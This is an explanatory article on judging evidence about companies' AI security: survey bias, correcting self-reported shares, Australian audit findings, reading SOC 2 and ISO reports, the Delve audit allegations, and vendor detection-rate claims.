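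The group answering can also shrink between one question and the next. IBM reported that 85% of organisations planned to spend more on security after learning about advanced AI models' hacking abilities, compared with "just 64%" who had planned to spend more after their breach. The 64% came from the original study. For the 85%, Ponemon went back to the same 602 organisations, of which 456 replied and 356 had heard of the new models. The 85% is a share of those 356, so about 303 organisations planned to spend more, or 50% of the original 602. The share of all 602 planning to spend more could have risen or fallen, depending on how the other organisations would have answered.

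Breaking results down by country or industry makes small samples even smaller. IBM (2026) describes a sample of 34 organisations in its release for the Benelux countries. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on a result of 50% would be 17 percentage points. If AI breaches were as common there as in the whole study, about seven of the 34 would have had one, and each organisation's answer would change a percentage of those seven by 14 points.

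### Surveys that seem to disagree

Published figures for AI policies and practices vary widely. The IANS survey found stand-alone AI policies at twice the rate that IBM found governance policies in the same year.

| Survey | Who answered | Paid for or published by | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT and the Home Office, 2025/2026 | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI, from a random sample | UK government | Specific cyber security practices or processes for AI risks | 24% |
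| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had suffered a breach | IBM | AI governance policy in place | 37% |
| IBM, 2026, as reported by ComplexDiscovery | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | IBM | AI governance policy in place | 32% |
| IANS, 2026 | 113 chief information security officers | IANS | Stand-alone AI policy | 66% |

Firm size could explain much, or even all, of the 42-point gap between the UK figure (24%) and the IANS one (66%). A company with nine employees seldom has a chief information security officer, so a survey of these officers leaves out most of the businesses in the UK survey. The main report from DSIT and the Home Office doesn't break down the AI practices figure by size, but it compares large businesses with all businesses in ten other areas of cyber security. In eight of the ten, large businesses were ahead by 35 points or more. For example, 72% of large businesses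 had carried out a cyber risk assessment, against 30% of all businesses, and 84% had trained staff, against 19%.

Company size is a less convincing explanation for the gap between IANS and IBM, because IBM's sample covers organisations of various sizes in 16 countries and regions. The wording may matter more. According to ComplexDiscovery, 32% of organisations in IBM's 2026 survey had a policy in place, 33% were still developing one and 35% had none. If security chiefs whose companies were still drafting a policy told IANS they had one, the comparable IBM figure would be 65% (32% plus 33%), almost exactly what IANS found. The match could be a coincidence, and the word "stand-alone" should have lowered the IANS figure, since it excludes AI rules inside a general security policy. Even so, counting policies still in development would double IBM's figure.

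The UK survey shows the same effect more clearly, because the same businesses answered both questions. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate that covers five areas of basic security. 5% of businesses held it, but 24% reported having the technical controls in all five areas. A writer could report either number as the share of businesses that "meet" Cyber Essentials.

The format of the questions also affects the answers. In the UK survey, interviewers asked some questions without suggesting answers, while online respondents saw a list of answers. DSIT and the Home Office note that people who see a list tend to pick a wider range of answers. A vendor's online form that lists twelve controls will probably record more of them than an interviewer who asks over the phone what controls the company uses.

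Nobody can say exactly how much of the spread in the table comes from firm size and how much from question wording. Separating the two would take a single survey that put both wordings to firms of every size. Without such a survey, it is a mistake to average the four results or to treat a middle one as the safest.

### What sponsored surveys are good for

A sponsor's influence is often easiest to see in what it emphasises. IBM, which sells security automation, told readers that one in four organisations had "still not adopted" AI and automation in their security operations, when it could have written that three in four had. When a survey's headline describes a minority, it is worth working out the majority's share too.

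Sponsored surveys can study events that are too rare for a random sample. Only 1% of businesses in the UK survey had experienced ransomware in the past year, or about 21 of the 2,112 sampled. A breach of a company's own AI is probably rarer still among small firms. IBM and Ponemon found about 126 organisations that had experienced one by recruiting organisations with breaches, which is a reasonable way to learn how such breaches happen. In the 2026 edition, the most common causes were compromised connected software and badly configured cloud systems, each at 27%. Both are ordinary security problems rather than attacks on the model itself, so a company could usefully check for them without knowing how typical IBM's sample is.

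These surveys are also fairly good at showing which controls are more common than others. A survey that attracts unusually careful firms will probably overstate how common every control is, but the ranking may still be right. In both editions of IBM's study, adversarial testing was the least common of the six AI governance controls that appeared in both years. It was also the least common of the four measures in the IANS survey, behind having a policy, logging prompts and auditing the AI inventory. Because the two surveys had different respondents and different wording, their shared finding that few organisations attack their own AI to test it is stronger evidence than either percentage alone.

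## Allowing for error in what organisations say about themselves

Random sampling helps a survey reach the right firms, but it can't stop them giving wrong answers. DSIT and the Home Office report that 22% of businesses in the UK survey didn't know whether they had any cyber insurance, and 18% didn't know whether they adhered to any of three security standards, even though the survey questioned the person most responsible for cyber security. Other respondents who didn't know presumably guessed, and readers of the results can't tell those guesses from informed answers.

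### How honest people give wrong answers

People are especially likely to be unaware of controls that someone else runs. Nearly half of UK businesses (48%) have an outside cyber security provider. If an interviewer asks a small shop's owner whether the shop monitors user activity, she might say yes because she assumes the provider does it, or no because nobody has mentioned it.

Respondents can also describe a policy as if it were a practice, and some questions encourage this. The UK survey asks whether firms have "a policy to apply software security updates within 14 days". A firm that has the policy but takes three months to apply updates can truthfully answer yes, and DSIT and the Home Office count that answer as action on managing vulnerabilities.

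People also tend to give the answer that makes their firm look responsible, and a manager may already have given it to customers many times. Someone at a small UK firm told the researchers that its leaders "just want to tell clients we are secure".

Respondents can also interpret the phrase "in place" loosely. For *The Governance Gap* (2026), the investment firm Georgian asked 252 technical decision-makers which AI guardrails their organisations "currently have in place". Human approval gates, where a person has to approve what the AI does, were the most common, at 75%. Only 29% reported "policy-as-code", software that enforces the rules automatically. Georgian concludes that firms rely on manual controls, which may well be right, but "approval gate" is also easier to interpret loosely than "policy-as-code". A firm where one team reviews some of its AI-written code could report having approval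 gates.

Most of these errors make adoption look higher than it is, but some make it look lower. The shop owner who doesn't know about her provider's monitoring will leave it out. A security chief who doesn't count an ordinary login as an AI control will also report too little, and one who wants a bigger budget has a reason to understate the controls in place. In general, a loose question about a control that it looks good to have tends to raise the figure, and a narrow technical question put to a non-specialist may lower it.

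### Correcting a reported share

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and explained how to adjust it. In a survey of organisations, the question corresponds to the test, and having the safety or security control corresponds to having the disease.

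The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of firms *with* the control that say they have it. Specificity is the share of firms *without* the control that say they don't. The firms that say yes are then a mixture of true and false claims:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

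Take an invented survey in which 26% of firms say they monitor their AI systems. Suppose that sensitivity is 95% and specificity is 85%:

true share = (0.26 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.11 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 14%

The reported figure is nearly twice the true one, even though most firms answered correctly. If the survey covered 1,000 firms, about 138 would have monitoring, and 131 of those would say so. Of the 862 without it, 129 would wrongly say they had it. About half of the firms claiming to monitor their AI would therefore be wrong, because far more firms lack monitoring than have it.

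For the same reason, a small change in specificity changes the estimate a lot. If specificity were 95% instead of 85%, the true share would be about 23%. The correction can also raise the estimate. If firms almost never claimed the control falsely (specificity 99%) but many didn't know that their provider ran it (sensitivity 60%), the reported 26% would mean a true share of about 42%.

Some error rates are inconsistent with the survey result. With a specificity of 70%, about 30% of firms would say yes even if none had the control, so a result of 26% could arise only by chance. The formula then gives a negative share, which is a sign that the error rates are wrong. It breaks down when sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, because firms with and without the control are then equally likely to say yes, so their answers carry no information about adoption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge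 Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figure becomes unstable close to that point.

### Measuring the error rates

Sensitivity and specificity are rarely known for questions about AI controls. To measure them, inspectors would have to visit a sample of firms and check whether the control was there. This validation sample must include firms that answered no, or the inspectors would miss controls that respondents had forgotten or didn't know about. Sensitivity is then the share that had answered yes among firms where inspectors found the control, and specificity is the share that had answered no among firms where they didn't.

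The inspected sample also has to be fairly large. Suppose that in the invented survey of 1,000 firms, the 95% and 85% came from inspections of a separate random group of 200 firms. The corrected share of 14% would then have a margin of error of plus or minus 7 percentage points under Rogan and Gladen's formula. The uncorrected 26% is wrong but would have looked more precise, with a margin of error of less than 3 points.

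The 200 inspections alone would give the true share to within about 5 points, which is more precise than the corrected survey. For a single survey, publishing the inspectors' findings would therefore make more sense. The error rates become more useful if later surveys repeat the question and firms haven't changed how they answer it.

An example from medicine shows how sensitive the correction can be to a small validation study. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) start from a study in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction reduces this to 2.4%, but they calculate a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the corrected estimate itself. The test's specificity came from a validation study with only 32 people who did not have HIV, one of whom had tested positive.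 If that person had tested negative, the correction would have raised the estimate from 5.3% to nearly 6%.

AI researchers use the same formula when one AI model marks the work of another, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether the comments in each of 65,704 pairs, all about scientific papers, were similar. The researchers estimated the model's error rates from a checked sample of 164 pairs, in which it had recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Someone can check a pair of comments by reading them, but checking whether a company really monitors its AI requires the company's permission and access to its systems.

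Analysts without a validation sample can still usefully test a range of plausible error rates. A conclusion that holds only when specificity is above 95% is weak.

### What auditors found

Some of the clearest evidence on how accurately organisations report on their security comes from Australia, where government agencies rate their own cyber security and auditors have checked some of the ratings. The audits cover ordinary cyber security, not AI.

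The Audit Office of NSW's *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy* checked agencies' self-assessments against the state's requirements, which included the Essential Eight, a national list of basic protections. All nine agencies had overstated their position on at least one of 20 mandatory requirements, according to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*. Seven couldn't produce evidence for their Essential Eight ratings. Seven had also signed the standard statement about their security without changing its wording to fit their situation.

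The audit found overstatement at all nine agencies, but that could mean as few as nine wrong ratings out of 180. An agency may also have a control that it lacks evidence for. The audit is good evidence that overstatement was widespread, but it doesn't give the error rates that the formula needs.

Federal audits have had mixed results. Australia's national audit office (ANAO) examined three bodies that had reported fully implementing controls from a shorter list called the Top Four, and found that two were wrong about one of the controls. But HR Career's *Cyber immaturity revealed* reports that in an ANAO review of 19 bodies, the only two that claimed to have reached the required level could both prove it. Most of the bodies had rated themselves well below the requirement, so many officials were willing to report bad news.

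iTnews' *Gov should seek 'external assurance' of cyber security maturity* reported that the Australian National Audit Office saw a "persistent optimism bias" overall in agencies' ratings of their own cyber security, and that a parliamentary committee agreed. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* reported that the federal government plans to pilot checks of the 2024–25 self-assessments.

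Such checks are still far from universal. The Audit Office of NSW's *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025) found that 59% of the agencies that submitted reports said they had no independent assurance of what they had reported. Only 66 reports covered 177 agencies, so a group's answer could easily hide one weak agency. Agencies also didn't report whether they complied where an outside company ran the control, so the figures could miss good or bad security there.

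Results from a few Australian agencies are not suitable inputs to the formula for private companies' AI controls. But the upward bias probably applies to companies too, since a company that sells to customers has at least as much reason as an agency to look good. "AI monitoring" is also a vaguer term than "software updates", which leaves more room for generous answers.

### The Cyber Essentials gap

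In the UK survey, 24% of businesses reported technical controls in all five areas of the Cyber Essentials scheme, but only 5% held the certificate. This gap is much weaker evidence than the similar-looking gap above, and it does not show that the other 19% made false claims.

Only 17% of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials, which limits how many could apply for its certificate. Some interviewees also found certification burdensome, and a small firm may not think it worth the time and money. Even among large businesses, where 64% had heard of the scheme, 70% reported having all five controls but 35% held the certificate.

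Still, some firms without a certificate would fail if they applied. One large manufacturer explained that its machines relied on old software that would not comply. A firm like that could answer yes in the survey because it has a policy of prompt updates, even though it runs machines that it can't update.

The 5% is also self-reported, because interviewers asked people whether they recalled adhering to the scheme and didn't ask to see a certificate. It represents about 71,000 businesses, which could easily be compared with the number of valid certificates to check how accurate the answers were.

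### Complete inventories and shadow AI

Sometimes one answer in a survey gives reason to doubt another. The Purple Book Community, a network of security leaders, worked with the security company ArmorCode on a survey of more than 650 senior security staff at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to ArmorCode's *The Purple Book Community Releases New Research* (2026), 90% said they had visibility into their AI footprint, but 59% confirmed or suspected shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval.

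At least 49% of respondents must have given both answers, since the two percentages add up to 149%. The answers can both be true, because a firm that can see its staff's AI use is more likely to discover unapproved tools. Confirming shadow AI may therefore be a sign of good visibility.

It is also unclear what the 90% claimed. The summary of Purple Book Community's *State of AI Risk Management 2026* (2026) first describes the figure as "full visibility" into AI use, then as visibility into AI data flows. TechInformed's *Seven in 10 firms see AI code flaws in production* describes it as visibility into data shared with AI. A company could easily have one of these without the others.

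The question about inventories is a better test, because an inventory that leaves out unapproved tools isn't complete. In the same survey, 86% claimed a complete AI inventory, but 57% of that group also admitted to shadow AI. On this strict reading, at least 49% of all respondents wrongly said yes, at most 37% correctly said yes, and at most 14% correctly said no. The specificity of the question would then be at most 14 ÷ (14 + 49), or 22%.

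The strict reading is probably too harsh. Some firms only suspected that they had shadow AI, and others may have taken the question to mean an inventory of approved tools. The claim was also somewhat informative, since 57% of the firms that said they had a complete inventory reported shadow AI, compared with, by implication, roughly 70% of those that did not. But the claim that 86% have a complete AI inventory is not safe to repeat.

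The survey's publishers make too much of another apparent contradiction. Among organisations with confirmed flaws from AI-written code in their live systems, 92% say their tools detect such flaws, and the publishers ask how the flaws got there if the tools work. But firms with poor tools may never confirm a flaw, so it makes sense that those that have found some trust their tools. The list of key findings also gives 92% as the share of all leaders who say this, when that share was 83%.

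By the time the results came out, ArmorCode was selling a product that records a company's AI use, so it had an interest in showing a gap between confidence and reality. To its credit, ArmorCode warns in its press release that the findings reflect respondents' perceptions.

### When a few answers decide the result

Wrong answers distort a survey's results more when it asks for amounts. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, point out that these errors don't cancel out, because a firm that lost $1,000 can understate its loss by at most $1,000 but can overstate it by any amount.

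The error then grows when researchers scale up the results. If 1,000 people represent a population of 200 million, each answer counts 200,000 times, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. In a 2006 US government survey of identity theft with almost 5,000 respondents, the researchers threw out two suspicious answers that would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion.

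"Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys" compares cyber crime surveys with surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the two averages must be the same. Most of the difference comes from a few men who claim a hundred partners or more. Cyber crime surveys have no second group whose answers would expose this kind of error.

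The argument applies to figures such as the average cost of an AI-related breach, total losses or the number of incidents. A few huge losses can pull up an average like IBM's $6 million for AI-enabled breaches, whether or not the firms describe those losses accurately. A mean far above the median (the middle answer) is a warning sign. Florêncio and Herley say that a mean about four times the median, roughly the ratio for US household wealth, already calls for special sampling of the largest cases. In the UK survey, businesses that had been victims of cyber crime suffered a median of three crimes in a year but a mean of 19. DSIT and the Home Office used the mean to estimate a total of 5.19 million crimes. As they suggest, some businesses probably are victims repeatedly, but the total still depends heavily on how accurately those few businesses counted.

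The argument applies much less to adoption rates, because one false yes in a survey of 1,000 firms moves the result by only 0.1 percentage points. False answers matter more when the survey asks about something rare. If 1% of firms have had a certain kind of AI incident and another 1% falsely report one, half of the reported incidents are false. A specificity of 99%, meaning that 99% of the firms that should answer no do so, would be excellent for a question about passwords but is too low for one about rare incidents.

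Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should put any faith in the cyber crime loss surveys they examined. NIST later took a more constructive approach. It preferred a survey with 8,079 responses and fully disclosed methods, and gave losses as a range, using assumptions that raised the upper estimate and reduced the lower one.

### Self-reports that deserve more trust

A self-report is more believable if the organisation checked its controls before answering. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that auditors found little evidence behind earlier self-assessments by the department that runs services for Australia's parliament, but that the department had tested its controls before making the one for 2024–25. The earlier and later self-assessments would have looked much the same in a table of results, so it helps to ask a company how it arrived at its answer.

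Questions about a specific event are better than questions about what is "in place". It is harder to exaggerate when answering "When did you last check who can log in to your chatbot, and which other AI tools did you check?" than "Do you have access controls for AI?" Good surveys also let people say they don't know and publish how many did. If no security chief in a survey reports any uncertainty, the survey probably didn't offer that option.

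Organisations' admissions of weakness usually deserve more trust than their boasts, although someone asking for a bigger budget may exaggerate problems. People are also franker when they have little to lose by telling the truth. In 2024, New South Wales agencies reported meeting only 31% of the state's requirements for protective controls. The state's cyber security office had told them to treat that year as a baseline and did not expect full compliance. If the same agencies report 80% once the office expects full compliance, some of the increase may come from less candid reporting rather than better controls.

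## Reading certificates and vendor documentation

An audit should correct many of the errors in self-reports, because someone outside the company checks the evidence. But buyers often see only a badge on the vendor's website or a "yes" in a questionnaire. The badge doesn't show which systems the auditors examined, when, or what problems they found, so a buyer can't tell whether the audit covered the product on sale.

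### What the common documents cover

SOC 2 reports follow standards from the AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the US. A company describes one of its systems and lists the controls that protect it, and a licensed accounting firm gives an opinion on them. Every report covers the AICPA's criteria for security, and the company chooses whether to add those for availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity" (whether the system processes data completely and accurately).

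In a Type I report, the auditor judges only whether the controls are suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report, the kind that Paradox.ai announced in 2019, also covers how the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, a company may have a rule that employees lose access when they leave. For a Type I report, the auditor might read the procedure and look at the settings on 1 June. For a Type II report, the auditor would pick some of the people who left in the past six months and check when their accounts were closed.

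Since each company writes its own list of controls, two companies with clean reports can have very different protection. Auditors never use the term "compliance" in SOC 2 examinations, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, but vendors often do. For example, LLM Gateway, a service that passes customers' requests on to AI models, announced that it was "SOC 2 Type II compliant". But the announcement also lists the areas covered as security, availability and confidentiality, so a careful reader can work out that the audit left out privacy and processing integrity.

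ISO/IEC 27001, the other standard in the Paradox.ai case, requires a company to assess its security risks, choose controls, check its own work and fix what it finds. Certification normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The certificate is brief, and its most important line is the scope, which might cover the whole company or only one office. A buyer should also ask for the Statement of Applicability, where the company goes through the standard's 93 reference controls and justifies any it leaves out.

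ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The company needs an AI policy, people responsible for it, and a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect people. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and the certifier doesn't have to test the model. A company could properly hold this certificate and still sell a model that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, if it had assessed that risk and was managing it by its own procedure.

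Some companies publish a self-assessment in a public registry. The best known is the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry, where a Level 1 entry is a questionnaire the company filled in itself and Level 2 requires an outside audit. A vendor that advertises its "STAR listing" without giving the level may have completed only the questionnaire.

| Document | What it supports | What it leaves out about the model |
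|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Suitable design of listed controls on one date | Whether the controls worked, and what the model does |
| SOC 2 Type II | Operation of listed controls over a period | Whether the model's answers are true or safe |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A working process for managing security in a stated scope | Everything except the security of the systems around it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A working process for managing AI risks in a stated scope | How often the model fails, and how badly |
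| Registry self-assessment | The company's own answers, on the record | Any outside check at all |

Despite its name, processing integrity may not cover the accuracy of a model's answers, because the auditor judges it against objectives that the company sets, such as delivering every response to the right customer. A chatbot could meet that objective perfectly with made-up answers, so finding out how a model behaves requires testing it.

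### How to read a SOC 2 report

Vendors usually share the full report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential. It contains the auditor's opinion, a signed statement by management, the vendor's description of its system, and a long, tedious table of controls with the auditor's tests and results. Most of the evidence is in that table.

A hypothetical vendor, Larkfield, sells a chatbot that answers questions from banks' customers. Larkfield states on its website, "Our AI is SOC 2 certified". A bank considering the chatbot asks for the report, which is Type II, and reads it in this order.

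1. **The auditor and its licence.** Only a licensed accounting firm can issue the report, and US state boards let anyone look up a licence. Other accountants also review each firm's work every three years, and many of the results are public. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026), who works for a seller of compliance software, collected 24,041 of these records and identified 261 firms that do SOC 2 audits. The records have gaps. A new firm can look for clients before anyone has reviewed it, as Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out, and the New York State Education Department (2026) reported that posted information was late and in some cases inaccurate. Larkfield's auditor has a licence and passed its last review. Larkfield chose and paid the firm, as is normal.

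2. **The scope.** The system description covers "the Larkfield Portal", a website where banks manage their accounts and pay their bills. It doesn't mention the chatbot, the model behind it or the database of customers' conversations. The bank now knows that the claim on the website is false. It reads on because it would be using the portal too.

3. **The period.** The auditor's tests cover 1 October to 31 March. It is now November, and Larkfield replaced its model in July. Larkfield offers a "bridge letter" for the months since March, but its own managers signed that letter, so it is a self-report.

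4. **The exceptions.** The auditor's opinion is "unqualified", meaning that no failure was serious enough to change the overall conclusion. There can still be failures in the table. Larkfield's rule is that a second engineer reviews every software change, and the auditor found no review for 2 of the 25 changes it picked out of 600. If it picked them at random, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 25%, or between about 13 and 150 unreviewed changes.

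5. **The excluded suppliers.** Auditors can "carve out" a supplier, which means that they don't test its controls. Larkfield's report carves out the company that hosts the portal. The bank needs that company's own report, and it asks who hosts the chatbot. Larkfield answers that the chatbot sends every question to another developer's model, a supplier that appears nowhere in the report.

6. **The controls left to the customer.** The auditor's opinion assumes that customers do certain things themselves. The bank would have to close the accounts of staff who leave and switch on the second login step, which is off by default. If it forgets, the portal may be unsafe without any fault in the report.

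7. **Whether the tests could have failed.** For software changes, the auditor compared dates in Larkfield's records, and some of the records failed. For incident response, the auditor "inspected the policy" and noted no exceptions, which would have happened with any policy at all. A third control couldn't be tested because no incident occurred. That is a legitimate result, but it tells the bank nothing about how Larkfield would handle an incident.

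An auditor who checks only a small sample can also miss failures. If engineers skipped the review for 5% of changes, an auditor who checked 25 changes would have a 28% chance of finding no skipped reviews.

So the bank has decent evidence about logins and software changes on a billing website last winter, and none about the chatbot. It could ask Larkfield to include the chatbot's systems in next year's audit. That would help show, for example, who can read customers' conversations, but the bank would still have to check separately whether the chatbot answers customers correctly.

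### The allegations against Delve

This way of reading assumes that the auditor did the tests. In March 2026, an anonymous writer disputed this for hundreds of reports.

Delve sells software that prepares companies for audits. Its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, left MIT in 2023 to build it, and the company soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In its AWS Marketplace listing, Delve offered help with ISO/IEC 42001 as well as the older security standards.

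In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), a pseudonymous client of the company Delve, alleged that the company wrote auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without checking. The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. The 575 linked files were 494 SOC 2 reports, including 259 of Type II, and 81 ISO 27001 forms.

The most widely repeated figure was 493 out of 494 reports. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by a company that sells whistleblowing software, described 493 reports as near-identical, "down to the same typo". The original claim was narrower, because DeepDelver had searched the files for one sentence, about software that scans devices automatically, and found it in 493 of them. Other odd sentences were in 492 or 493, but the typo was in the 259 Type II reports. The shared sentences prove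 that the reports shared a template, but DeepDelver's claim that little else varied rests on comparing reports side by side. According to DeepDelver, customers supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart.

The shared sentence also comes from the system description, which is the company's responsibility. A copied description is sloppy, but an auditor could still have tested the controls properly. The test results are more damaging because the auditor has to write them. DeepDelver alleged that all 259 Type II reports had the same tests and the same results, including the missing word in "because there no security incidents reported".

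All 259 also recorded that no customer had left during the audit period, so the auditor couldn't test whether the company deleted former customers' data. If each company had a 99% chance of losing no customers in three months, which is generous, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.99 to the power of 259, or about 7%. At 90% per company, it would be about one in 700 billion. It is much more likely that the statement came from the template.

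DeepDelver's other main claim was that the conclusions existed before anyone had gathered the evidence. Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict and test results although the customer hadn't yet supplied its description, diagram or signature. This doesn't prove the claim, since those customers might have uploaded their evidence elsewhere on the platform. But the spreadsheet also contained test entries for companies that didn't exist, with names like "g" and "sdf", and DeepDelver showed a draft for "g" with a page headed as the independent auditor's report. If the files are genuine, the software was filling in the auditor's part by default. It would then matter whether auditors did real tests afterwards and changed the text where the results called for it.

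### Delve's answer

Delve denied the allegations on 20 March, TechInformed reported. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve said that it gives auditors access to the evidence and gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It described overlapping language as "expected" because many companies adopt the same controls from the same standards. It also said that the templates came from auditors and that the ready-made board minutes and policies were "starting points only".

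This is a reasonable explanation for identical lists of controls but a poor one for identical results, since some companies should fail tests that others pass. Delve's response doesn't address the missing word or the drafts that already contained conclusions.

DeepDelver compared the leaked drafts with the published reports to address the best possible defence, that the auditors changed the drafts later, and found no difference except a digital signature. DeepDelver shows the comparison for two companies and says the rest were the same, which any customer with both versions could check.

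Kaushik later apologised to customers for the inconvenience in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. He announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen the data and used it for a smear campaign with "fabricated claims" and "cherry-picked screenshots". Even if that is how the files got out, theft would not explain why 259 sets of test results were the same. Fabrication would matter, but by Kaushik's own account the attacker copied a real audit spreadsheet.

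DeepDelver's motives are hard to judge from outside, and some of the post is speculation about who knew what. But DeepDelver also admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, sent customers false answers based on them, and kept quiet in the hope of winning deals. This part is more believable because it is embarrassing to admit. The post also describes a public "trust page" that listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises the company had never done. Delve's software had allegedly filled in that page before the company started any compliance work. A trust page deserves no more belief than any other self-report, even when it appears next to an auditor's badge.

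### How customers, investors and courts responded

According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve customers Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced that they were moving to rival platforms. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), Scape said that its controls existed independently of Delve and that the only question was whether anyone had properly verified them. Scape is right to distinguish the two, because an unsound audit doesn't prove that controls are missing, though it leaves a company's customers with only the company's word that they exist.

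In late March, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM's software, which connects applications to AI models. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, was one of the companies affected, and Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that it had confirmed a breach. Delve had handled LiteLLM's SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification. Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*, announced that LiteLLM would redo both certifications with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later reported that the recertification was complete.

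People soon began discussing the two stories as one, but nobody has shown that a better audit would have stopped the attack. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) reports that the attackers first compromised a security scanner and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. A careful auditor might have noticed that such credentials were poorly protected, or they might have been outside the audit's scope.

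The Tech reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April. Kocalar called this "parting ways". In a leaked message quoted by Captain Compliance, Y Combinator's chief executive wrote that the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. By then, Delve had also been accused of passing off another start-up's open-source software as its own, which it denied. The removal therefore shows that Y Combinator had lost confidence in the founders, but it isn't a finding about the audits.

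Captain Compliance also describes a leaked recording in which Delve's chief executive doubts that an audit partner reviewed any evidence and seems comfortable with that. If authentic, the recording would be stronger evidence than any comparison of texts. But Captain Compliance promotes a Delve competitor as its partner and often presents allegations as facts, so its description doesn't settle the matter.

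The lawsuits are still at the allegation stage. Contractors filed five suits against Mercor in the first week of April, and one of them also named Delve and the company behind LiteLLM, according to Captain Compliance. At least one other named only Mercor, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. WeMoral reports that a class action accusing Delve of "sham security audits" was filed on 21 April in the federal court for Northern California. Hausfeld filed a proposed class action over the breach in the same court on the same day, according to its *Mercor Data Breach*, and this may be the same case. None of these accounts describes a ruling on whether Delve's reports were genuine. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable, which could include Delve's customers.

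Accountants have responded to the general problem. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a firm's SOC 2 work is "nonconforming", meaning that it fails professional standards, if its engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. An alert in May 2026 gave peer reviewers guidance on such cases. An earlier alert, in December 2022, warned that auditors might rely on compliance software without testing whether its information is complete and accurate, according to Maner Costerisan's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles*.

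The easiest precaution for a buyer is to read the results in the report and check whether they could describe any other company. If the vendor is willing, a short call with the auditor is even better. The buyer can ask which records the auditor sampled and what surprised them.

### What a good audit achieves

A properly done Type II audit is much better evidence than a survey answer because the auditor has chosen which records to check and has a licence to lose. The exceptions are especially valuable because few vendors would volunteer information like Larkfield's two unreviewed software changes.

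Preparing for an audit can also lead a company to create new controls. A company that has to show an auditor when it closed each former employee's account needs to record those dates, and will probably notice any accounts it forgot to close. Annual visits under the ISO standards give it a reason to maintain these controls after it is certified.

Software can improve audits by letting auditors pull data directly from a client's systems instead of accepting dozens of screenshots, SOC specialists told the Journal of Accountancy. They also worry that marketing fast audits pushes firms to cut corners. KPMG says standard sets of controls may not fit a company's systems unless someone with judgement adapts them. This mismatch is likely at an AI company, where a standard template will cover who can log in to the cloud account, but perhaps not who can change the instructions that the chatbot receives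 before every conversation.

Buyers can reasonably give a vendor with a sound, recent audit report more credit than one without, on the questions the audit covers. A small vendor without a report may be just as secure, but the buyer would have to do more of the checking.

### Claims about how well a product works

Vendors of AI security products also make claims that no certificate covers, such as "detects 99% of attacks". Such a number means very little without details of the test that produced it.

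Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages to a chatbot are malicious. A filter that catches 99 of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless messages will block 999 harmless ones, so only 9% of the messages it blocks are attacks. "Accuracy" can be even more misleading, because a filter that never blocked anything would classify 99.9% of these messages correctly.

A useful test report therefore includes at least:

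- the version of the product and its settings;
- the number of attacks and harmless cases in the test, and where they came from;
- the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless cases blocked, given separately;
- whether the developer had used the same cases, or very similar ones, to build the product;
- whether the attackers could adapt after seeing what the filter blocked;
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and when.

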